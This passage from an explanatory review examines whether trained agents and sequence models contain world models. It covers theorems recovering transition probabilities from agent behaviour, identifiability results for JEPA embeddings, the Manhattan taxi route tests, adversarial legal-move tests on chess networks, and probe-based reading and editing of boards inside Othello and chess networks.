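If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most 5 openings is 0.42 and the chance of at most 6 is 0.61. A perfect robot therefore turns right when k is 5 or less and left when k is 6 or more. Anyone who sees it switch at 6 out of 20 can estimate the probability at about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the full table of transition probabilities, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. If P is the true probability and n is the goal depth, they prove that the error is at most

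√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Some values of this bound:

| Goal depth | Failure rate | Largest error when P = 0.5 | Largest error when P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

An agent that usually fails can still reveal a lot through its choices if its goals are long enough, but those choices reveal less about rare events. At depth 51, even a perfect agent's choices may leave an error of 0.02 in the estimate of a true probability of 0.01, so we cannot rule out that the event never happens. Such an agent could get a rare rule wrong, such as en passant in chess.

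The result does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. With a one-step goal, the robot cannot use a separate action to place a bet, because the action that reveals its choice is also the action being tested. If two buttons open the door equally often, pressing either one is perfect behaviour for every one-step goal, whether they work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, even perfect one-step behaviour does not limit what the transition probabilities could be.

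Experiments tested the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that had learned from records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. But the average error was still low, and it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth the agents could handle. This suggests that good average performance may be enough, at least in a very small world.

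The recovered model covers less than the one from interventions because it contains the probability of each next state after each action, but not the causal relations between things that change in the same step. If air pressure and the needle always move together within one step, the transition table does not show which moves the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that handling new goals takes strictly less causal knowledge than handling new environments.

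*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random. For these agents, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. For example, the robot could choose between the door opening on the next press and the door staying shut for several presses in a row. If the true probability of opening is 0.3, a perfect robot prefers three failures in a row (a chance of 0.34) to one opening, and one opening to four failures in a row (0.24). Those two choices alone show that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32.

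The other extension covers agents that can't see the full state. The theorem still holds for them, even if every state looks the same. Such an agent could not navigate, so it is surprising that it needs a model. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts. The agent needs skill only for the opening bet, and it can win that bet without ever learning that it did. If the goals were defined by what the agent observes instead of by the true state, an agent that sees every state as the same would not need to know the transition probabilities.

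This makes me read the original theorem more modestly. Its goals are almost quiz questions about the transition probabilities, so I'm not very surprised that an agent that answers them all correctly has that information. It is an open question whether the more ordinary goals people give an agent, such as tidying a room within ten minutes, would reveal as much. Cifuentes suspects that adding a penalty for slowness could make the extended result false.

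### Learning by predicting embeddings

These theorems show what an agent must have learned if it is competent. Other researchers study whether a given training method leads to the right variables.

Much of this work concerns the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. An encoder network turns each observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the embedding of one frame predictable from the embedding of a related frame, so the network need not predict every pixel. Training must also stop the encoder from giving every frame the same embedding, which would make prediction perfect but useless. A version called LeJEPA does this by pushing the embeddings towards a standard normal distribution in every direction.

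Kori and Russo distinguish two senses in which such embeddings could be right. Strong identifiability requires any two models that fit the data to be identical, while identifiability up to an equivalence allows them to differ in harmless ways, such as relabelling.

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove an identifiability result for worlds whose hidden variables are independent and normally distributed. Each variable drifts at random between frames, with a correlation of ρ between its old and new values, and an unknown, possibly very complicated process turns the variables into observations. The encoders that do best on LeJEPA's objective are then exactly those whose embeddings are a rotation or reflection of the hidden variables.

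The proof splits each number in the embedding into a linear function of the hidden variables, a squared part, a cubed part and so on. Between frames, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the squared part ρ² and the cubed part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part therefore makes the embedding less predictable, so the best encoder's output is linear in the hidden variables. This rules out the nonlinear distortions that methods based on independence alone cannot, but a rotation can still mix size with brightness.

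Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds of this general type, the guarantee holds only when the variables are normally distributed. With other distributions, the most predictable features are stretched or squeezed versions of the true variables.

The rotation is harmless for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with the embeddings gives the same plans as planning with the true variables if rotation doesn't change the cost function. For example, rotation preserves the distance to a target but changes a penalty on brightness alone.

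In simulations that met the assumptions, LeJEPA recovered up to 2,048 hidden variables with an R² above 0.999, where R² is the share of variation explained and 1 is perfect. Klindt and colleagues also tested it on images of a simulated two-jointed arm. When they drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, R² reached 0.95. When the images came from a trained policy moving the arm towards targets, the joint angles never explained more than half of the variation in the embedding. A linear readout of each joint still scored about 0.8 at the best setting, but plans made with these embeddings took the arm on longer routes. The policy's data broke several assumptions at once, so the test does not show which one mattered most.

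Even where it applies fully, this theorem establishes little about causal structure. It assumes that the hidden variables do not influence one another, so there are no causal arrows between them to recover, and it leaves out actions.

### What actions add

Suppose a room's temperature, measured as a deviation from its target, follows this rule:

next deviation = 0.9 × deviation + 0.5 × heating + noise

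In one example, a thermostat always sets the heating to −0.4 times the room's deviation from its target temperature. As a result, each recorded deviation is 0.7 times the previous one, plus noise. A model in which the heater does nothing and the room drifts back to its target by itself fits these records as well as the correct model does. But it would badly mispredict the temperature if somebody switched the thermostat off.

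In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for a JEPA that also receives the actions. They assume normally distributed hidden variables and linear effects, and show that training recovers both the state and the effects of actions, again up to a rotation or reflection, if two conditions hold.

One condition is that every hidden state variable, and every weighted combination of them, must be more predictable than any curved function of the variables. Suppose that the present state and action explain 90 per cent of the variation in one variable's next value. They can then explain up to 81 per cent of the variation in its square. If they explain only 50 per cent of the variation in another variable's next value, the guarantee no longer holds, because a curved function of the first variable might be easier to predict than the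 second variable. Errors changed smoothly as Zhang and colleagues crossed this boundary, so a model that falls just short of the condition may still do well.

The other condition is that actions must vary even when the state is the same, and the thermostat's never do. Adding some random variation to them would make the heater's effect identifiable, but if the variation is small, large errors are still possible. If σ is the size of the random part, a model with a small prediction error on the recorded behaviour can have an error 1/σ² times as large on freely chosen actions. With σ at 0.1, the error can be 100 times as large. Zhang and colleagues construct a model with errors this large, but this doesn't show that training usually produces one. In their experiments, models trained without random variation predicted the recorded behaviour accurately but made large errors on other actions. Planners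 that used those models often ended up far from where the models predicted.

When a world model is trained on recordings of experts, the better and more consistent the experts are, the less their actions vary in a given situation, and the less information the recordings contain about what other actions would do. The arm that moved purposefully towards its targets also provided worse data than random sampling of its positions. Klindt and colleagues therefore recommend gathering data with something close to a random walk.

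Actions can also remove the rotation. In *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026), the action changes how each hidden variable evolves. If one action makes an object's size fluctuate more, and another does the same for its brightness, a mixture of size and brightness no longer fits as well as the separate variables do. For d hidden variables, the theorem requires 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects, or eleven actions for five variables. Each variable can then be recovered separately, but in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. The theorem allows the variables to influence one another from one moment to the next, but not within the same moment.

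Liu and colleagues built a JEPA on this principle and scored it by matching each number in the embedding with a true variable and averaging the correlations. In simulations, the score rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty. In a robot-manipulation environment, a decoder could reconstruct the true state from one comparison system's embeddings with an R² of 0.989, but that system's matching score was only 0.485. Its embeddings contained almost all the information about the true state, but their individual numbers didn't correspond closely to individual variables.

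Recovering the variables did not guarantee the right causal arrows between them. In simulations where the matching score was around 0.96, the recovered causal graph had an F1 score of at most about 0.70. F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that the method finds, and a perfect graph scores 1.

### Extractable from behaviour or represented inside

Some atlases have a chart of the distances between cities. If the distances are measured in straight lines on a flat surface, the chart determines a map, up to rotation and reflection, and a short program can draw it. But the chart is not itself a map, and a traveller who looks up one distance is not using one.

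The theorems about agents leave open whether a network stores the right actions or calculates them from a causal model. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone with enough time could calculate the same answers from either. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorems, and so would a network that calculated transition probabilities and planned with them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else.

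If an outsider can reconstruct the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, then the activations that produce those choices, taken over all the goals, must also contain the information needed to reconstruct them. But the reconstruction may be long and complicated. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires a simple function that computes the state from the activations, and an agent could meet the conditions of both theorems without meeting that requirement.

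A real network is also far too small to store a separate answer for every goal, so it must reuse something across goals. A compact model of the world is an obvious candidate, and I think this is a good reason to expect one in a very general agent. But this argument only concerns which explanation is most likely, and the theorems don't prove it. The network could instead reuse a large collection of rules of thumb, each good for one family of goals.

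The two approaches can also disagree in the other direction. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly with it, its choices would be a poor guide to the model, but a probe could still find the model in its activations. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that acts well according to its own beliefs, whether or not they are true. Their procedure recovers such an agent's beliefs, so it could reveal a wrong model.

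They are wary of editing activations to show that an agent has a world model. Assuming that the agent will respond sensibly to such edits comes close to assuming that it has a causal model, so they see a risk of circular reasoning. That risk is real for a proof, but an experimenter can make the edit and measure the response instead of assuming it.

None of these papers shows that a working system meets its conditions exactly. Nobody can test an agent on every possible intervention, and even in the 20-state world the agents failed at some goals. Many environments also violate the condition that an agent must be able to get from any state to any other. In chess, for example, a captured piece never returns to the board. The results for JEPAs depend on particular distributions and on observations that reveal the complete state, and Klindt and colleagues admit that observations alone can't establish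 whether the hidden variables of the real world are normally distributed.

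## Testing outputs: legal moves, equal positions and forced errors

When researchers know the rules of a domain, the simplest check on a network's outputs is the legal-move test. They give the network the beginning of an unseen game and check whether the move it rates most likely is legal. Early studies of chess and Othello networks relied partly on this test, and good networks pass it almost every time.

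### Why nearly perfect is not enough

In theory, testing for legal moves could settle whether a network has recovered the rules of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) study worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, called deterministic finite automata. They define a network as recovering such a world if it can generate exactly the sequences the rules allow. They prove that this is so if and only if, after every valid sequence, the network gives some probability to every valid next token and none to any other. The proof is short because a sequence is valid exactly when each of its steps is valid.

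The result does not cover networks that are only nearly right. Vafa and colleagues show how badly these can go wrong by using a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal unless the column is full. Suppose a program ignores the game and picks a column at random. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent, of the possible states. In all of those states the program's move is legal, although the program contains no information about the board. With six rows, as in ordinary Connect-4, the figure is only 34 per cent. Whether a score of 99 per cent is impressive therefore depends on the domain.

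### Looking further ahead

Two positions may allow the same moves now and different moves later. Once an automaton's redundant states have been merged, the Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two different states, some continuation is valid from one and not the other. But that continuation may be long. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect-4 boards for which the shortest such continuation has four moves, while about 9 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

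They turn the theorem into two kinds of measure, compression and distinction. A much smaller game can illustrate them. It has two columns, A and B, with room for three discs each. The sequences AB and BA lead to the same state, with one disc in each column, so a network should accept the same continuations after both. Compression measures how often it does. A pair of sequences that lead to the same state scores 1 if the network accepts exactly the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise.

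The sequences AB and AA lead to different states, but the legal-move test cannot distinguish them because both columns are still open in each. Column A has room for two more discs after AB and only one after AA, so the continuation AA is legal after AB but not after AA. The same is true of ABA, BAA, ABBA, BABA and BBAA, in which only the last move is illegal after AA. Distinction recall is the share of these six continuations that the network accepts after AB and rejects after AA. Distinction precision is the share of the continuations accepted by the network only after AB that really are legal only after AB. The program that picks columns at random has a recall of zero for every pair of states.

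Real networks give almost every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a token as accepted only if its probability is above 1 per cent. They can't check every possible continuation, so for the compression test they generate 30 from one sequence and check that every token in them is also accepted after the other sequence.

### The streets of Manhattan

Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn a street map from directions alone. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gives a start and a destination, then lists the moves between them as compass directions, such as N or SW, and ends with an end-of-ride token. The sequence does not include the intersections the taxi passes along the way.

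Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, each on a different set of routes. The first set contained the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides from early 2014 (2.9 million sequences). The second contained routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly lengthened some streets to imitate traffic (31 million). The third contained random walks of up to about 100 moves (91 million). The first network had 89 million parameters and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

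By the usual standards all three did very well. Close to 100 per cent of their next moves were legal. For starts and destinations that had not occurred together in training, between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-path network really were the shortest. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations more than 90 per cent of the time. The new measures gave a different picture:

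| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

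The last columns come from a test in which the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen move with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1 per cent of moves cut the shortest-path network's success from 99 to 69 per cent. Its training routes average about 39 moves, so only about a third of rides would contain a detour at that rate, and it seems that a single unexpected turn usually made the network fail.

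Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They asked the networks for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and fed the routes to a program that kept every intersection in its true place. The program drew the real streets a route followed and, wherever the route left them, added the false street that let it continue through the longest stretch of its remaining directions. Even the random-walk network's map was full of streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers.

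Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network might have the right map and just make occasional mistakes. They took correct routes and changed one direction at random in 20 per cent of them, to match the share of the network's routes that were invalid. The map reconstructed from these altered routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the one reconstructed from the network's routes. This is good evidence against isolated, random mistakes as the explanation. However, a network that had the right map but sometimes lost track of its position would make a different pattern of errors, perhaps several wrong turns in a row, and the control does not reproduce that pattern.

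### A wrong map, or a lost driver?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that the random-walk network does lose track of the taxi's position. They found a distinct pattern of activations for each intersection. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections, they could read the taxi's position from these patterns at least 90 per cent of the time. They then replaced the pattern for the taxi's intersection with the pattern for another one. For 94 per cent of intersections, the network chose the correct move for the substituted intersection in more than half of the trials. The activations also encoded most of the streets. Probes trained on the activations identified the intersection that each legal move would lead to with 89 per cent accuracy when tested at intersections left out of their training.

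The network makes illegal moves because the patterns for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of its activations and overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. The network then picks a move that is legal at that intersection but may be illegal at the true one. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns. In the test, 57 per cent of the illegal moves happened in long rides that were still far from their destination, with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 to go. Such states made up 5.4 per cent of the test rides and 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides.

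A network can get a low compression score even when it recognizes that two routes end at the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of such routes. In every pair, they could read the correct intersection from the activations after both routes, yet 94 pairs failed the compression test. These pairs failed because of what happened later in the ride. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, compression fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, while the rate of illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand.

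The scoring rule makes this plausible, because a pair passes only if every move in its 30 continuations clears the cut-off. If each continuation has 80 moves, that is 2,400 moves. A network that failed at random on one move in 3,000 would score only about 0.45.

I would not dismiss the original test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with detours from 63 to 72 per cent, but many failures remained. Their defence also covers only networks trained on random walks. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, they could reliably identify only 13 and 17 per cent of the intersections. Vafa and colleagues' probe had done much better on those networks, perhaps because the two groups read the activations in different ways.

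The 1 per cent cut-off, which Balogh and Jelasity call ad hoc, is another weak point. The random-walk network's compression rises from 0.16 at a cut-off of 10 per cent to 0.99 at one in a million, but at that lower cut-off its distinction recall falls to 0.11 because the network accepts almost anything. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is incoherent at every cut-off. That seems too harsh at one in 10,000, where its compression is 0.79, its distinction precision 1.00 and its distinction recall 0.97. The choice matters less for the two networks trained on shortest routes, because their distinction recall is at most 0.34 at every cut-off tested.

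Later work has raised the scores. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving. A standard network then scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85 per cent of rides with 75 per cent detours. A network that also had to predict its own next activations reached 0.71 and 95 per cent. But higher compression scores did not always come with better detour results. A network trained to predict several tokens ahead reached 0.64 and 95 per cent, and JTP, another multi-token method, reached 0.32 and 87 per cent. Vafa and colleagues had treated the agreement between their measures and the detour results as evidence that the measures worked. These results weaken that argument for the compression measure, at least among networks trained on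 random walks.

A network can also merge histories too readily. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened a link from A to D, which never occurs in the data. To correct this, they tied each longer-range prediction to the network's actual later activations, and they report that it then produced more legal routes and handled disturbances better.

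### When good moves hide the rules

A perfect model of drivers who always take the shortest route would give no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and a perfect model of a chess champion would give almost none to a legal blunder. Neither would meet Vafa and colleagues' definition, which requires a model to treat every legal continuation as possible. Low distinction recall in a network trained on skilled behaviour may therefore be a sign of accurate prediction.

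A model can also score low on compression without being wrong. In the routes with traffic, a driver's earlier turns are evidence of which streets are slow that day, so two ways of reaching the same corner can justify different expectations about the rest of the ride. The opening of a championship game is likewise evidence about the players. This explanation doesn't work for random walks, because the taxi's earlier turns have no bearing on what comes next once its position, its destination and the number of moves so far are fixed.

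Failures after detours are harder to dismiss, since the researchers only asked for a legal route to the destination. Even so, a network could predict the training data perfectly and still fail this test, because the data contain only shortest routes and never show what to do after a wrong turn. A network that had learned the streets would still find a route, while one that had learned only which turns usually follow which, for a given start and destination, would have no basis for choosing the next turn.

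Othello gives the sharpest contrast. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained, one on randomly generated legal games and the other on championship games. The two networks do about equally well on the legal-move test and on probes of the board. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The championship network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the moves with random legal ones, the network trained on random games still completed 97 per cent of its games without an illegal move, while the championship network completed 5 per cent.

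The taxi study can't establish that models learn the rules from random data but not from skilled play, because its random walks were also by far the largest dataset.

### Logic puzzles and language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on a seating puzzle. Three people sit in three seats, and each statement, such as "Person B is two seats away from Person C", rules out some arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements still possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements left only one arrangement. But its compression score was 0.21, meaning that when two sets of statements led to the same state, it usually gave different answers about whether some further statement was consistent with them. The best compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 (110B).

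The scoring is again strict. The researchers tried five further statements per pair and failed the pair if the model's verdicts differed on any of them. A model that judged each statement correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would give matching verdicts on all five only 37 per cent of the time. GPT-4's score corresponds to agreement on about 73 per cent of individual statements, which is unreliable but far from random.

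These models were superseded long ago, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The more recent *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) tested language-model agents in three simulated environments and found that they became worse at tracking the state over the three steps before their first invalid action. As the tasks became more complex, the agents went from mostly succeeding to always failing. One of the two models was GPT-4o mini, which is also old, so these results are also weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

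### Opponents that look for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity need no cut-off because they check only whether the network's most likely move is legal. This also answers the complaint about skilled play, since a good player's preferred move is always legal. They deliberately search for positions that cause the network to choose an illegal move.

The researchers trained 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training methods. Three datasets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which the chess program Stockfish played White, and 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. The first training method was ordinary next-token prediction. The second trained the network to give every legal option equal probability, so that it wouldn't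 learn to treat bad moves as illegal. The other two methods were the same as these, but with a board probe trained together with the network.

On unseen games, the networks trained on the small datasets made legal moves 94.65 to 96.71 per cent of the time. Those trained on the 10 million random games, the Stockfish games or the Lichess games did so 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had each network play Black from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from its own training data. White always played legally and chose its moves in one of five ways. White won the test if the network made an illegal move or declared an unfinished game over.

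The table shows how often White succeeded against two of the networks trained by next-token prediction. The last column gives results from another test of the Lichess network, in which games began with 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening.

| How White chooses its move | 10 million random games | Lichess, familiar opening | Lichess, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply as likely as possible | 97% | about 39% | 86% |
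| Misleads the board probe as much as possible | 54% | about 6% | 25% |
| The network's least likely legal move | 52% | about 7% | 37% |
| A random legal move | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| The network's most likely legal move | 17% | 29% | 35% |

The attack that looks for illegal replies was the strongest against every network, succeeding at least 97 per cent of the time against all 12 networks trained on random games. Playing the network's least likely move, the kind of detour Vafa and colleagues had used as an adversarial test, often worked no better than playing a random one. A network can therefore fail badly against one kind of unusual play even if it withstands another.

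The Lichess network looks much sounder than the network trained on random games when play starts from familiar openings, which seems to contradict the Othello result. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was only staying close to the kinds of game it had seen, and the results from random openings support this. The strongest attack succeeded in 67 per cent of games after 20 random moves, 79 per cent after 40 and 86 per cent after 60. The random openings were also longer than the familiar ones, so some of the increase may come from starting later in the game. But the rules of chess don't depend on how a position arose, so a network that applied them to the current board should not have become so much worse.

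A network trained on random games can be less sound than one trained on high-quality games. When each network was trained on 500,000 games with ordinary next-token prediction, random moves by White beat the one trained on random games 95 per cent of the time and the one trained on high-quality games 82 per cent. Training on more games of the same kind helped both networks.

Not every success for White reveals a gap in the rules the network has learned. About 70 per cent of the Lichess games ended early, mostly because somebody resigned. When White played the moves that the Lichess network rated most likely, the network failed mostly by declaring the game over, which may accurately imitate a person resigning. Resignations cannot explain false endings for the random games, because none of those games ended early. Yet false endings made up about half of the strongest attack's successes against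 the network in the table.

Game length also affects the results. No training game exceeded 150 moves, and many networks became extremely unreliable soon after that point. Networks of this type learn separate parameters for each place in a sequence, so the later places had no training. This matters most for the networks trained on all the legal options. White's random moves eventually beat the Lichess version 91 per cent of the time, but those games lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, compared with 50 for the ordinary Lichess network. Comparing final success rates therefore makes training on legal moves look worse than it is. The length limit doesn't explain all the errors, though. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with 24 networks of the newer LLaMA design, which represents places in a sequence differently. These were even less sound, and most of their errors came before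 move 150.

A single forced error disproves the claim that a network always follows the rules, which Balogh and Jelasity set out to test, but it does not show that the network fails to track the board. The network trained on 10 million random games makes illegal moves in 0.14 per cent of positions. If an attacker could inspect 800 possible positions in each game against a network with that error rate, they would find at least one error in about 67 per cent of games, even if the errors were scattered at random. An attacker can therefore have a high success rate against a network that is right about nearly every position it meets.

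The kind of mistake a network makes is more informative than the number of mistakes. If it tries to move from an empty square or move its opponent's piece, it probably represents the board incorrectly. Balogh and Jelasity found that other errors were usually more common, such as moving a piece that is blocked or cannot stop a check, jumping over pieces, or castling illegally. Any of these could come from representing the board incorrectly or from applying a wrong rule to a correct representation.

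## Reading and editing the board inside Othello and chess models

To find out whether a network makes an illegal move because it represents the board incorrectly or because it applies a wrong rule, researchers train a probe to read the board from the network's activations. They then change the activations until the probe's output is a different board, and check whether the network's moves change to match.

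### Training and scoring a probe

The Othello network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained has eight layers, and after each move every layer produces a list of 512 numbers, called activations. A probe takes one of these lists and predicts whether a given square, say E6, is black, white or empty. For each option, a linear probe multiplies every activation by a separate weight and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can also respond to combinations of activations. Researchers train the probe on positions whose true board they know, without changing the network, and then test it on positions they held back.

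The probe's score has to be compared with a baseline, because about 53 per cent of squares are empty and a probe that always predicts "empty" would be right that often. A probe can do better even on an untrained network with random parameters, because the activations preserve some information about which squares the players have used. The table gives the lowest error that Li, Hopkins and colleagues found at any layer.

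| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 1.7 per cent is about one wrong square per board, and 9.4 per cent is about six. The nonlinear probe was hardly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so it evidently could not work out the board from whatever information about the moves a network with random parameters preserves.

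The network trained on random games made illegal moves 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship network and 93 per cent for the untrained one. To rule out memorization, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. It still made illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time on sequences that were not in its training data, though the training games may have reached some of the same boards through other orders of moves.

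### Changing the board

Suppose the probe reads a white disc on E6. To change it to black, Li, Hopkins and colleagues would adjust the network's activations in small steps, each calculated to make the probe more likely to read black, until it did. They left the network's input, the list of moves, unchanged. If the network uses the board that the probe reads, its most likely moves should now be those legal with a black disc on E6.

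Editing one layer is often not enough. Later layers also draw on the activations for earlier moves, which still contain information about the original board. In one example, the original disc reappeared at the next layer. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each of the last five layers.

The researchers tested 1,000 positions, changing one square of the network's internal board in each. If the changed board had N legal moves, they took the N moves the network rated most likely and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Errors come in pairs, because every illegal move among the N takes the place of a legal one, so at least 94 per cent of the edited positions had no errors.

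The edits worked at least as well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where they cut the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network was not trained on these boards, so it cannot have memorized their legal moves. This does not show that it learned the general rule, because a network with many separate rules of thumb for short rows of discs could also pass the test. Whether an Othello move is legal depends only on the lines of squares running out from it, and an impossible board can consist entirely of lines that are familiar from training.

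Editing one square at a time also shows which squares matter to a given move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because strong players consider much more than legality.

### Why "mine and yours" worked

The linear probes did poorly because the researchers had trained them to distinguish black from white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. At the best layer, a linear probe classified about 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. A linear probe trained with black and white labels reached only 75 per cent, roughly the score from identifying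 every empty square and guessing the colours of the discs.

The network predicts moves for both sides, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Converting these labels into colours requires knowing whose turn it is, because "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's.

A linear probe can't make that conversion. Suppose it adds a weight a when a disc is mine and a weight b when it is Black's turn, and classifies the disc as black when the total is above a cut-off. The disc is black when both conditions hold (total a + b) or neither does (total 0), and white when only one holds (total a or b). The two black totals and the two white totals each sum to a + b, so the black totals can't both be above the cut-off while the white totals are both below it. A nonlinear probe can respond to the combination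 of conditions, which is why it succeeded with the black and white labels. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a network lacks the information, since the researchers may have chosen unsuitable labels.

The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc from yours to mine, Nanda and colleagues added a constant multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly fewer than with the original step-by-step method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, repeated this kind of edit with nearly perfect results.

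This is better evidence than the original edits. A step-by-step search can exploit any quirk in the activations that fools the probe, and the quirk can differ from game to game. An edit that adds the same direction in every game is much less likely to succeed this way.

A linear probe could also read which discs the latest move had turned over. When Nanda and colleagues removed this information for one disc, the network usually changed its moves as if that disc had not turned over, and the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore represents something about how the board changes as well as its current state. But it can't be updating the board one move at a time, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

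Even this network does not always seem to rely on the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probe read every square correctly with the first layer at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. This also happened when they counted only the squares that made the moves legal. Late in a game, a large share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. But edits still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may combine several mechanisms, and a later analysis went further, describing the network as a "bag of heuristics".

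### A chess network and the skill of its players

The successful Othello edits all used a network trained on random games. Karvonen (2024) tried the same approach with human chess games in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. Earlier attempts with human Othello games had worked poorly, and Karvonen suspected that the dataset, about 130,000 games, was too small. Karvonen trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from Lichess. The networks read ordinary chess notation one character at a time, and more than 99.5 per cent of their moves were legal.

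A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares in the 16-layer network, compared with 75 per cent in an untrained network. The error rate for the 16-layer network works out to an average of one wrong square in every four boards.

To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5 to 92 per cent. Without the edit, most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece.

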